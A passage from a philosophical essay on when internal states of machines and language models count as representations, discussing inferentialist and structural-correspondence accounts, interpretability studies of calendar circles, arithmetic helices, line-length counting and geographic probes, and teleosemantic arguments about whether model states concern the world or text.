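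A slightly more complex controller could pass this test with a very small model. It might store the fact that the heating warms the room by 2 degrees an hour. At 4 a.m. the room is at 15 degrees, and it has to be at 19 by 6 a.m. The controller divides the 4-degree difference by 2, gets two hours and turns the heating on immediately. It has combined two states to reach a result about a temperature that the room doesn't have yet. If the room is still cold at 6 a.m., a wrong figure for the warming rate could explain why.

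A delivery robot that plans its routes has learned which rooms in an office have doors between them. It searches this map for a way from the post room to the laboratory and finds a route through the hall. If someone locks the hall, the robot deletes that link and finds a route through the kitchen. A model-free robot that had only learned to head for the hall would keep doing so until repeated failures lowered the value of that action. The planning robot can also find its way to rooms it has never been sent to before. It clearly counts as a user of its map, because it combines the links to find many different routes, and the routes are right because the links match the doors.

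Müller could reply that the map still means nothing to the robot, since the search would run the same way if the programmers thought it was a map of a railway. The names make no difference to the robot, which would take the same routes if the programmers renamed the kitchen "X17". But if they swapped the kitchen's links with the laboratory's, the robot would get lost. The relations in the map therefore affect how the robot navigates, whatever anyone calls them.

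### When is a cause also an inference?

In all of these systems, one physical state causes the next. An inference in a machine must consist of such causes, so the question is which causal processes also count as inferences.

The philosopher William Ramsey demands that an internal state meet a "job description" before we call it a representation. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) quotes a version in which the state's role must be one that is most naturally or justifiably viewed as representational. Responding reliably to something is not enough. In Poldrack's example, beta cells in the pancreas respond to blood sugar with electrical activity very like that of neurons, but few philosophers would say that they represent blood sugar in the way that brains represent the contents of thoughts.

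Poldrack admits that this definition is less precise than one might like. One way to sharpen it is to require that a state be decouplable, meaning that it can do its job without causal contact with its target. Poldrack thinks this requirement is met in experiments where researchers stimulated cells in the visual cortex of mice, and the mice behaved as if they had seen something that wasn't there. This makes the requirement too easy to meet. If you push the strip in a thermostat with your finger, the heating comes on even in a warm room. The strip is doing its usual job without its usual cause, but that doesn't make it a representation. It is more impressive when a system uses a state in the target's absence without outside help, as the planner does when it works out a route through rooms it isn't in.

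Ramsey's demand therefore gives a reason to require that a system combine states. We can describe the simple thermostat completely without mentioning what the strip stands for. We could in principle list every physical step of the planner's searches, but the list wouldn't explain why such different searches all end in usable routes. They do because the links match the doors. The thermostat and the planner differ in degree, and the heating controller falls somewhere between them.

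The Othello network could be closer to the planner or to the table. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, so a network that works out legal moves from an internal board has to combine the states of several squares. The Othello network might instead have stored answers for familiar sequences of moves. Freeborn reports that it still did well when researchers removed large parts of the game tree from its training data, which rules out a plain table of past games but not a collection of smaller shortcuts.

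### Does inferentialism leave out the mechanism?

Astobiza (2025), in *Neural representations*, argues against starting with an inferential account. Suárez's theory suits *imposed* representations, such as the diagrams and equations that scientists make. Brains, and perhaps some artificial networks, have *intrinsic* representations, which arise from the system's own workings and serve other parts of it. In the visual cortex, for example, the arrangement of neurons corresponds to the arrangement of light on the retina. Astobiza thinks that the brain needs such correspondences to compute quickly and reliably, so an account that treats them as optional leaves out the physical mechanism. Such an account is also of little use to doctors, who can treat a neural circuit but not an "inferential capacity".

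One of Astobiza's arguments mistakes inferentialism, a theory of what makes something a representation, for a method that an animal could use instead of accurate vision. Astobiza imagines an animal that uses an inferentialist account to represent an approaching predator, draws the wrong conclusion and gets eaten.

An inferentialist can answer the main objection by distinguishing the means of representation from its constituents. In the visual cortex, the means would be the spatial correspondence that later stages of processing rely on, and we identify it by describing the mechanism. Even if brains can't work without structural correspondences, it doesn't follow that all representations need them. Astobiza accepts much of this, calling the need for correspondence an empirical matter rather than part of the definition of representation, and agreeing that correspondence alone is not sufficient.

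The inferentialist could also say that Suárez never meant to explain brains. In 2003 he set aside the question of how humans evolved the capacity for mental images. But Astobiza points out that the 2024 book presents force and capacity as the most general necessary conditions for *cognitive* representation, which seems to include brains.

Astobiza's complaint that Suárez leaves representational force unexplained is harder to answer. For a drawing, that force comes from people's intentions and shared practices. If the user is a layer of a network, it has no intentions and takes part in no shared practices.

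### What could replace representational force?

Astobiza's own proposal is that the direction of causal flow determines which thing represents the other. Signals pass from the senses through several stages of processing to the muscles, so the visual cortex represents the scene. But activity in the visual cortex depends on light reaching the retina, the cup that reflected the light, and the lamp that produced it. All of these come earlier in the causal flow, so its direction doesn't determine which of them the activity is about. The proposal also fits plans badly, because the robot's planned route represents a journey that comes later and that the route helps to cause.

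Poldrack uses the training objective to decide what counts as an error. Researchers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that people don't notice, yet a network labels it "gibbon". Poldrack counts this label as an error because people trained the network to classify objects correctly. Without that standard, one could argue that the network's "gibbon" state really means "gibbon or altered panda", and that it has made no mistake. The approach works well for outputs, because the training images came with correct labels, but less well for hidden states, which nobody labelled. The Othello network's objective, for example, penalises bad predictions of the next move but not errors in the internal board.

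A third option is to look at what the consumer needs to succeed. If the four-state network controls a boat's rudder, the boat stays on course only if the states match its heading. If the network instead controls a machine that sows seeds, the crop grows only if the states match the season. What the consumer needs can therefore determine whether the states represent heading or season, which structure alone couldn't, without anyone interpreting them.

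This doesn't always settle what a model represents. Suppose the delivery robot learned its map on the second floor of the office and is then moved to the third, which has exactly the same layout. All its routes still work. For Pesonen, an error shows up when predictions don't match observations, so no error shows up here. Weinstein and colleagues prove a related result about a robot whose internal state always determines what its sensors will read. If the robot and its surroundings can get from any combined state to any other, the robot's internal states must match the states of its surroundings, meaning that matched states give the same sensor readings and still match after the same command. Two floors that always give the same readings would match the robot's states equally well.

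Pesonen accepts that a model may have no determinate referent, as long as it serves its purpose. But a person who used a plan marked "second floor" on the third floor would have the wrong plan, even if every turn it showed was correct. The robot's map has no such mark unless the people who deployed the robot supply one. If they sent it to deliver a parcel to the second floor and it went to the matching room on the third, they would say it had gone to the wrong room, although nothing in its map or planner would indicate a mistake.

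## When does a structural correspondence inside a network do representational work?

The delivery robot finds the laboratory because the links in its map match the doors in the office. Many philosophers of mind think that a structural correspondence, a mapping that preserves some relations, can become a representation when a system depends on it in this way. They require the system to *exploit* the correspondence, which means succeeding at a task because the correspondence holds.

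Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, call structural similarity the "fuel of success" of the system that uses it. They mean that the similarity is causally relevant to the system's success, in the interventionist sense that changing the similarity would change how well the system does. The robot's map passes this test, because deleting correct links from it makes the robot's routes worse and restoring them makes the routes better. Accidental matches fail the test. For example, emptying the drawer whose contents matched the four-state network wouldn't affect anything the network does.

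Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, quotes Lee and Calder's summary of what most of these accounts have in common. The system performs a task, such as finding its way to a place. The outcome depends on a component that structurally resembles things relevant to the task, and success depends on how closely the component resembles them.

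### Detectors and maps

A smoke alarm is a detector that responds to smoke by making a noise, and nothing in it has to correspond to how one fire relates to another. By contrast, the relations between a map's parts guide what its user does.

The same cells can work in both ways. Williams discusses the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in one location. Alone, a place cell is a detector. But cells for neighbouring places also tend to excite each other strongly, so the pattern of connections corresponds to the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain runs this network "offline" to find the shortest way to a goal. Suppose the cell for the nest excites the cell for the tunnel, which excites the cell for the food. Activity spreading from the nest cell then traces a route through the tunnel to the food before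 the rat moves.

The contrast between structural representations and detectors is not very sharp. Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium* summarises an argument by Corey Maley that structural representations are the same kind of thing as analogue ones, such as liquid thermometers. A thermometer preserves structure because its column rises with the temperature. By that standard, many detectors have a structure that corresponds to something.

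The difference must then lie in how the rest of the system uses the structure. The simple thermostat uses one state at a time, whereas a frost warning uses the relation between two heights when it compares the column at 6 p.m. and 9 p.m. to work out when the temperature will reach zero.

### Shea's account

Nicholas Shea develops a detailed version of this idea in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Williams draws on it to separate two requirements.

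The first condition, causal sensitivity, is that later processing within the system must respond to the relations among the vehicles, not only to each vehicle separately. Shea imagines neurons that differ slightly in colour, in shades that happen to correspond to some relation in the environment. The shades still wouldn't represent that relation, because no process in the brain responds to differences in colour.

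The second, success relevance, concerns whether the target matters to the system's success. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its own patterns, the asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog eats.

This requires a standard for success. For Shea, the successful outcomes of a behavior are the ones that made it persist, whether through natural selection, contributions to the organism's own survival, or learning from feedback. Frogs' habit of snapping at small, dark, flying things lasted because those things were usually nutritious, so a frog that catches an inedible speck has failed. For a neural network, the relevant process is training.

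### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a network places the days of the week at equal distances around a circle. Neighbouring days are 360/7, or about 51.4, degrees apart. To find the day $n$ days later, the network can rotate the starting point:

$$\theta_{\text{answer}} = \theta_{\text{day}} + n \times \frac{360^\circ}{7}$$

"Three days later" is always a rotation of about 154.3 degrees:

| Starting day | Starting angle | Angle after rotation | Answer |
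|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 154.3° | Thursday |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 205.7° | Friday |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | 257.1° | Saturday |
| Thursday | 154.3° | 308.6° | Sunday |
| Friday | 205.7° | 360°, the same as 0° | Monday |
| Saturday | 257.1° | 411.4°, the same as 51.4° | Tuesday |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 462.9°, the same as 102.9° | Wednesday |

A network that answers this way uses the circle. One operation works for all seven days because the points are in the same order as the days.

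The circle can also misrepresent the week. Suppose training leaves the points for Thursday and Friday swapped. The network will output Friday for three days after Monday, and Thursday for three days after Tuesday. It will still get "one day after Monday" right, because that rotation doesn't involve either misplaced point. The swap explains which answers are wrong, and undoing it would correct them. A different error occurs if the circle is in order but the network starts from the wrong point. If it is asked for three days after Friday but starts from Thursday, it will output Sunday instead of Monday.

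Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles like this in real language models. They asked the models 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of seven days and seven intervals, and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143.

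To test whether the models used the circle, Engels and colleagues moved the starting day's activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. The models' answers shifted towards the right answer for the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the new day. In Mistral, they also tried points throughout the circle's plane and found that the answer depended on the point's angle around the circle.

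The experiment shows that the models use a day's position on the circle, but not that they use the relations between positions. A network that treated the seven points as arbitrary labels and looked up each answer in a 49-entry table would respond to the swap in the same way. Sprevak and Fallon report a similar worry about brains from Krakauer and Ramsey, who argue that calling a neural state a mere "causal mediator" often explains as much as calling it a representation, and that the evidence should include how higher-level computations use the state.

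GPT-2 gives a further reason for caution, because it has the circles too but they don't help it answer these questions. It answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months correctly, which is about what guessing would achieve.

### Do the points between the days mean anything?

If the circle represented time continuously, a point between Tuesday and Wednesday might stand for Tuesday night. Engels and colleagues found some support for this when "very late on Tuesday" moved Mistral's activation towards Wednesday.

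Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth curve through Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the seven days of the week. When they pushed the activations along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. When they pushed in a straight line from one day to another, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with differences between the model's answers, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances.

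But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the smooth change depends on intervening late in the network. When they intervened in an early layer of the same model, the output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. Neighbouring days were between 44.33 and 59.81 degrees apart, fairly close to the 51.4 degrees of even spacing. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts.

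Gupta and colleagues then asked the model to predict the hour of an event. Moving the activation along the circle, up to halfway to the next day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or just over a minute. A push of the same size in a direction that did distinguish early from late changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore has information about the time of day, but not along the circle. Researchers can draw a curve through the data between the days, but this model doesn't seem to use that curve to represent anything.

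### Addition on a helix

Rotation does seem to occur in language models, but with numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models that add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activation for a number is well described by a line that tracks the number's size and four circles on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and one circle make a helix, the shape of a screw thread, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix.

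On a circle with period $T$, the number $a$ has the angle $360^\circ \times a/T$. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 6 + 8:

| Period | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Sum, without full turns | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | It is even |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | It leaves 4 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | Its last digit is 4 |
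| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | It is about 14 |

The last circle could in principle give the answer by itself, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. They are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2, so a small error is less likely to turn 14 into 13 or 15.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by giving GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and then replacing that number's activation. Inserting the real activation for the right number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Inserting the value predicted by the helix, which uses only nine quantities, raised it by 7.21, while the value predicted by a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

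They also fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, and inserting its values had no such effect. This control was needed because a flexible enough formula could fit almost anything. The result shows that the correspondence depends on the real order of the numbers, so it isn't one of the matches that someone can always invent.

These experiments still left a gap. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the final position in the prompt contains a helix for the sum, and identified the layers that build it, but couldn't isolate how those layers combine the two original helices. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

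$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\,\cos b - \sin a\,\sin b$$

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came closer in Llama 3.1 8B. They found 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in one layer, that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. Removing these neurons cut the model's accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the others in that part of the layer cut it only to 86 per cent.

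The neurons form groups that match the periods of the circles. One neuron in the group with period 10 responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00, which share a point on that circle. The neurons in each group contribute vectors that together point to the angle of the sum. This is good evidence of sensitivity to relations, because each neuron's behavior depends on where a number lies on a circle, and the same neurons are used for many different sums.

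The model also uses these neurons for calendar questions. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, which it then converts to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving activations between prompts. Activations from "6+8=" could make a question about months produce "February", and activations from the question about August could make an addition prompt produce "14". Activations from questions whose answers were 3 and 15 before conversion produced different numbers when moved, although both answers correspond to March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

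Although this model arranges months and days in circles, it doesn't answer these questions by rotating around them. This result doesn't show how Mistral or other models answer the questions, and Llama may use the circles for something else. The circles may also exist simply because of patterns in the training text, as Gupta and colleagues note.

Separating the steps also helps to locate errors. When Llama gave the wrong answer to a question about months, such as which month is twenty months after October, the transferred activations still gave the correct sum (10 + 20 = 30 in this example) in 63 per cent of cases. In those cases the model had represented the sum correctly but failed to convert it to a month.

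### Counting characters on a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a clearer case of exploitation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* examines how the model predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives no information about how many characters each token contains. It has to calculate the current line's length, compare this with the usual width, and determine whether the next word will fit.

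In one prompt, lines can be up to 50 characters long and the current line has 42, leaving room for 8 more. The likely next word is "aluminum", which needs 10 characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. The model correctly predicts a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's activations for character counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, most of which fits into six dimensions. When they removed those dimensions, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the activation for 42 characters with the average activation for other counts, and doing this in just the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model started a new line.

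As with the days, this shows only that the model uses the position on the curve. The evidence about relations comes from the weights. The model has a second curve for the line width. Certain attention heads, which pass information between tokens, rotate one curve to line up with the other at an offset. Each count then matches a slightly larger width, so a head responds strongly when the line is nearly full. This works whether the width is 50 or 120. Several heads use different offsets, and their combined output gives a more precise estimate of the space left. Replacing that estimate with one for a different amount of space also changed the prediction.

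The relation the model uses is therefore the difference between the count and the width. The mechanism works only if the curves have corresponding orders, because otherwise a single rotation couldn't line up every count with the right width.

The model can also misjudge the length of a line. In files that record changes to computer code, the characters "@@" can mark a sensible place to start counting. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary text without changing the length of the line. Some heads that normally attend to the previous line break then attended partly to the "@@" instead, and the model became much less likely to predict a line break where one belonged. When they asked the model which of two lines was shorter, its answer depended on how much text followed the "@@".

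Shea's account gives a reason to say that the model has misrepresented the line, rather than correctly represented the number of characters since the last marker. Training rewarded correct predictions of line breaks, and in ordinary text those depend on the length of the whole line. Counting from "@@" is useful in a record of code changes but leads to failure here.

### Aren't correspondences too cheap?

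A critic could object that the account still relies on structural correspondence, which is found everywhere. The circle of seven days also matches the repeating notes A to G, just as the four states matched both the seasons and the compass headings.

Only the circle's match with the days, not the notes, explains why a network that rotates the circle answers calendar questions correctly. Many of its answers would become wrong if people reordered the days, but reordering the notes would not make them any less accurate.

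This reply leaves some ambiguity because it picks out a target only when a task gives different results for different targets. The layout of the robot's two identical floors therefore isn't enough to determine which one its map represents. Shea's appeal to history can help here, since the robot learned its map from the second floor. It helps less when two structures always occurred together during training, because both were then present whenever the network succeeded.

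### How this differs from Suárez's account

For Suárez, the relation that someone uses doesn't have to be structural. A decorator who holds a paint card against a wall relies on a shared colour, not on relations among the parts of the card. The relation doesn't even have to hold, as when a drawing shows a red bridge in black lines and the colours don't match. But a system can't *exploit* a correspondence that doesn't hold, because such a correspondence can't explain the system's success.

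The accounts therefore treat bad models differently. Suárez can count even a hopeless model as a representation, but on Shea's account a network can misrepresent something only if its internal model has previously helped it succeed. An Othello network's internal model of the board may represent nothing early in training, if it hasn't yet helped the network predict a move. This drawback seems acceptable in exchange for an account that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

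The two accounts can still be combined. Williams points out that some defenders of structural correspondence claim only that it explains some representations, and that other representations depend on correlation or something else. A follower of Suárez could accept exploited correspondence as one means of representation among many.

### Williams on language models

The structures in the arithmetic and line-length studies correspond to numbers and to features of text. Williams asks whether language models that only read and write text also exploit correspondences with the world beyond text.

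There is plenty of evidence that such correspondences exist. Words with similar meanings have similar activations. In an early language model, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". Abdou and colleagues found a modest match between how similar colours look to people and how similar the activations for their names are. Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of language models.

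Williams argues that these findings don't establish representation. Some of the matches could be coincidences, and others could be side effects of a match with text. If people use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts because the colours are similar, a model that tracks only the contexts will also match the colours.

As evidence of causal sensitivity, Williams cites a study by Merullo and colleagues of how a model answers questions about capital cities. When the model's intermediate answer was "Poland", it added a vector that changed the answer to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the intermediate answer was "China" produced "Beijing". Williams speculates that the model might work out the offset from France to Paris and apply it to Poland. If so, it would be using a relation between activations. The evidence is incomplete, since the intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

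Success relevance is harder to establish because people can describe a model's task in different ways. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard. A model that answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. Williams, following Shea, uses the model's training to decide which description applies. Initial training rewards accurate prediction whether or not the text is true, but fine-tuning on people's ratings can reward answers *because* they are true, which gives the model a task that concerns the world.

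Even a model trained only to predict text might exploit a correspondence with the world to make its predictions. Williams proposes testing this by separately changing the model's correspondence with the world and its correspondence with patterns in text. For example, writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the cities that appear most often with each country. The change that improves performance more would point to the correspondence the model exploits.

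The closest experiment that Williams describes is by Chen and colleagues, who found directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude. The models got much worse at naming a city's country when the researchers pushed the activation for that city away from its real coordinates, but only slightly better when they pushed it towards those coordinates. But both models were trained only to predict text, and Chen and colleagues scored them on whether their answers were true, not on how probable the answers were as text. They also didn't test a rival correspondence with patterns of words. Williams concludes that text-only models could represent the world by exploiting structural correspondences, but that researchers haven't yet shown that they do.

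## Are a language model's states about the world or only about text?

Suppose a language model's activations for "Lima" correspond to the city's location on the west coast of South America. They also correspond to how people use the word, because writers mention Lima with Peru and the Pacific. A state that tracks a city's location will usually also track how its name appears in text. Williams asks which of the two correspondences a model exploits, and theories of representation differ on whether the state is about the city or the text.

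### A map made from place names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models. They gave the models tens of thousands of names and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They trained a linear probe, which predicts a place's latitude by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. A similar sum predicts the longitude, or the date of an event.

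They tested the probe on names it had not trained on and scored it with

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum (y-\hat y)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y$ is the true value, $\hat y$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

| What the probe predicted | Names | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
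| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Date of *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

More complicated probes did little better. Asking the model where a place was before naming it made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the predictions worse.

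Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe could score well even if the model had no map and only registered which country each place is in. The probe could learn each country's position from the training examples and put every place in the middle of its country. To test this, they trained the probe with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. For the largest model, this share rose from 7 per cent to 16 per cent when the place's country was left out of training. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the other countries but in the wrong position, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the model has more than a list of countries.

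They also found single neurons that tracked place or time. Setting one time neuron to different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book appeared. Turning off one place neuron most worsened predictions of text about climate, such as the standard code for a tropical savanna. The model therefore uses some of these states, but it uses them to predict text.

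### How much of the map is in the words?

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors. Each word has one fixed vector that summarises which other words tend to appear near it, and a name with several words gets the average of its words' vectors. These vectors scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on the worldwide places and between 0.42 and 0.57 on years of death. Llama-2 7B does much better on both. But when Barenholtz used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, so that two towns with the same name had different vectors, the scores rose to 0.79 and 0.80. Llama-2 7B scored 0.82 on the same historical figures.

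Llama-2 still located places more accurately, with half of its predictions within about 760 kilometres of the right location, compared with 2,450 kilometres for the article vectors. But much of a good score comes from getting the country right. Always guessing the average position of places in the correct country would score about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predicted latitudes and the real ones was only 0.35, though well above the 0.06 for one set of word vectors.

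Barenholtz also looked at which words carry the information. The vectors for eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while those for western places were closer to the names of American universities, though none of these words states a coordinate. Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe can't distinguish a model of the world from associations between words, but doesn't conclude that language models lack such a model.

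Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain where such maps come from. They start from a pattern in text:

$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,C(d_{ij})$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is how often two words appear near each other, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are how common each word is, and $C$ depends only on the distance $d_{ij}$ between the things they name. "January" appears near "March" about as often as "June" near "August", after adjusting for how common the words are, because both pairs are two months apart. Karkada and colleagues proved that this pattern makes word-vector models arrange the months in a circle. A similar pattern for places lets a linear probe recover their coordinates.

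The circle survived the removal of every sentence that mentioned two months. Many other words also vary with the time of year ("snow" and "harvest" are likely examples), so the months keep their order through how often they appear with those words. Patterns in text are enough to produce the map, so finding a map doesn't show that a model goes beyond text. But the patterns exist because there are seasons, which supports the view that the model's states are about the world.

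Text can encode the geography of a place that doesn't exist. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, who found that the wording of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. A probe that recovered that map would have found something about the book rather than about a real place.

### Why information doesn't choose between them

Informational accounts hold that a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a strict definition of this in 1981. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that, on his definition, a state carries the information that something is so if and only if the probability that it is so, given the state and suitable background conditions, is 1. Few states in Llama-2 can meet this standard for a city's exact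 location, because the predicted locations are often hundreds of kilometres off. Other philosophers require only that the state make the fact more probable.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reduces our uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

$H(X)$ is our uncertainty about $X$, and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once we know $Y$. Suppose there are eight towns, four in Peru and four in Chile, and a network has one state for the Peruvian towns and another for the Chilean ones. If we don't know which town someone means, our uncertainty about its country is 1 bit, as with a coin toss. Knowing the network's state removes that uncertainty, so the states carry 1 bit about the country. If writers also use "Peruvian" vocabulary for exactly the four towns in Peru, the states carry 1 bit about vocabulary as well.

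Now suppose writers describe one of the Peruvian towns as though it were in Chile, and the network follows the writers. Its states now carry 0.95 bits about vocabulary and 0.55 bits about the country. This is an instance of a general result. When a model's activations $A$ depend on the world $W$ only through text $T$,

$$I(A;W) \le I(A;T)$$

If a state always represented whatever it carried the most information about, a text-only model could never represent a city rather than text about the city.

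But this argument would also imply that our visual states represent patterns of light and never mountains. The same inequality applies to eyesight, since the brain gets visual information about a mountain only through the light that reaches the retina. The fact that a state carries more information about an intermediate step isn't a good reason to treat that step as what the state represents.

### The disjunction problem

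Jerry Fodor raised a related objection, the disjunction problem. Suppose a model has a state that usually occurs when it reads about London in England, but also occurs when it reads "We drove from Toronto to London", which is about London, Ontario. Intuitively, the model has mistaken the Canadian city for the English one. But if 90 of the state's last 100 occurrences involved the English city and ten involved the Canadian one, the state correlates best with "London, England or London, Ontario". If that is what the state represents, it was right all 100 times. Any apparent error disappears if its cause is added to what the state represents, as with the altered photographs of pandas that a network labelled "gibbon".

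Dretske later answered that a state represents what it carried information about at the end of a learning period. If anything else triggers the state afterwards, that is an error. It is hard to say when a person's learning ends, but a network's weights stay the same after training, so the idea applies unusually clearly to networks. It still has two problems. The training text probably included London, Ontario, and the model may have confused the two cities during training too. And throughout training, the state carried information about the use of the word "London" as well as about the city.

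### How selection history explains error

Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed in the mid-1980s, adds the idea of a function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because it helped earlier animals survive and so partly explains why hearts still exist. A heart has failed if it stops pumping, but not if it pumps well without making a noise.

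Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, applies this to monkeys that make different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The leopard call makes listeners run into the trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them look down. A call is true when the listeners' response suits the situation, so the listeners, as consumers of the call, help to fix its content. Even if a monkey makes the leopard call at a moving bush, the call doesn't mean "leopard or bush". The habit of climbing trees at this call lasted because it helped monkeys survive leopards, whereas climbing a tree to avoid a bush never helped any monkey survive.

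In the same way, a network's "London" state could mean the English city even though text about London, Ontario sometimes activates it. Training kept the state because it was useful when the text concerned England, and confusing the two cities didn't contribute to that usefulness. Activating for the Ontario city therefore counts as an error, regardless of how anyone interprets the state. This doesn't settle whether training kept the state because it tracked the city or because it tracked how people write about the city.

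### The case for content about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's states can be about the world if they carry information about things in the world and training selected them because they carry that information.

They think the information condition is fairly easy to meet. People who write about the world are in contact with it, so their text carries information about it. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium and have learned about it from other people, but our thoughts are still about uranium. Language models also learn about the world from people, although they learn everything this way.

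For the selection condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. Their clearest example is preference tuning, in which people compare two answers and training makes the preferred one more likely. Suppose the judges choose only for factual accuracy, so they prefer "Lima is in Peru" to "Lima is in Chile". Training then strengthens internal states that help the model produce true answers, and those states acquire the function of tracking facts. They keep this function even if the model sometimes gets the facts wrong.

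In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) objects that fine-tuning contributes little to what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if it determined whether their states have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a simple organism can have states with content and that an impressive system might have none. This is a good reply, but fine-tuning can give a function only to the states it affects, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that their argument covers only subjects where the judges reward accuracy.

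It also doesn't apply to the place-and-time study, because Gurnee and Tegmark used the base versions of Llama-2, which had not been fine-tuned. For these models, Coelho Mollo and Millière have to rely on their more tentative argument about pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. There are far more sentences about the world than facts for them to describe. Suppose a model has to deal with 1,000 towns and 100 ways of asking which country a town is in. It could store 100,000 separate answers, or one country for each town and 100 sentence patterns, which makes only 1,100 items. Training therefore favours internal states that track the facts behind the sentences.

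They think this argument works best in domains with strict rules, such as Othello. It is weaker for cities. An efficient model needs some variable that many sentences share, but that variable could be a place's location, its country or the kind of text where its name usually appears.

Since history matters on this account, two identical models can differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that gets the same weights as a trained model by chance. It would give the same answers, but its states would represent nothing. They also imagine a model that goes through only pre-training but by chance ends up with the weights of a fine-tuned one. Its states would lack any content that the other model's states got from fine-tuning.

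### The case for text and human beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), starts from the same theory but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that current language models have trouble meeting the requirement about selection history. It claims that the states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning how often words appear together, and that fine-tuning shifts what they represent towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and in people's ratings of a model's answers.

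The three possible contents usually agree, so the dispute matters most in cases where they don't. Suppose a model's state places a town in Chile:

| Where the town is | Where texts put it | Where raters think it is | If the state is about the world | If it is about text | If it is about human beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Chile | Chile | Wrong | Right | Right |
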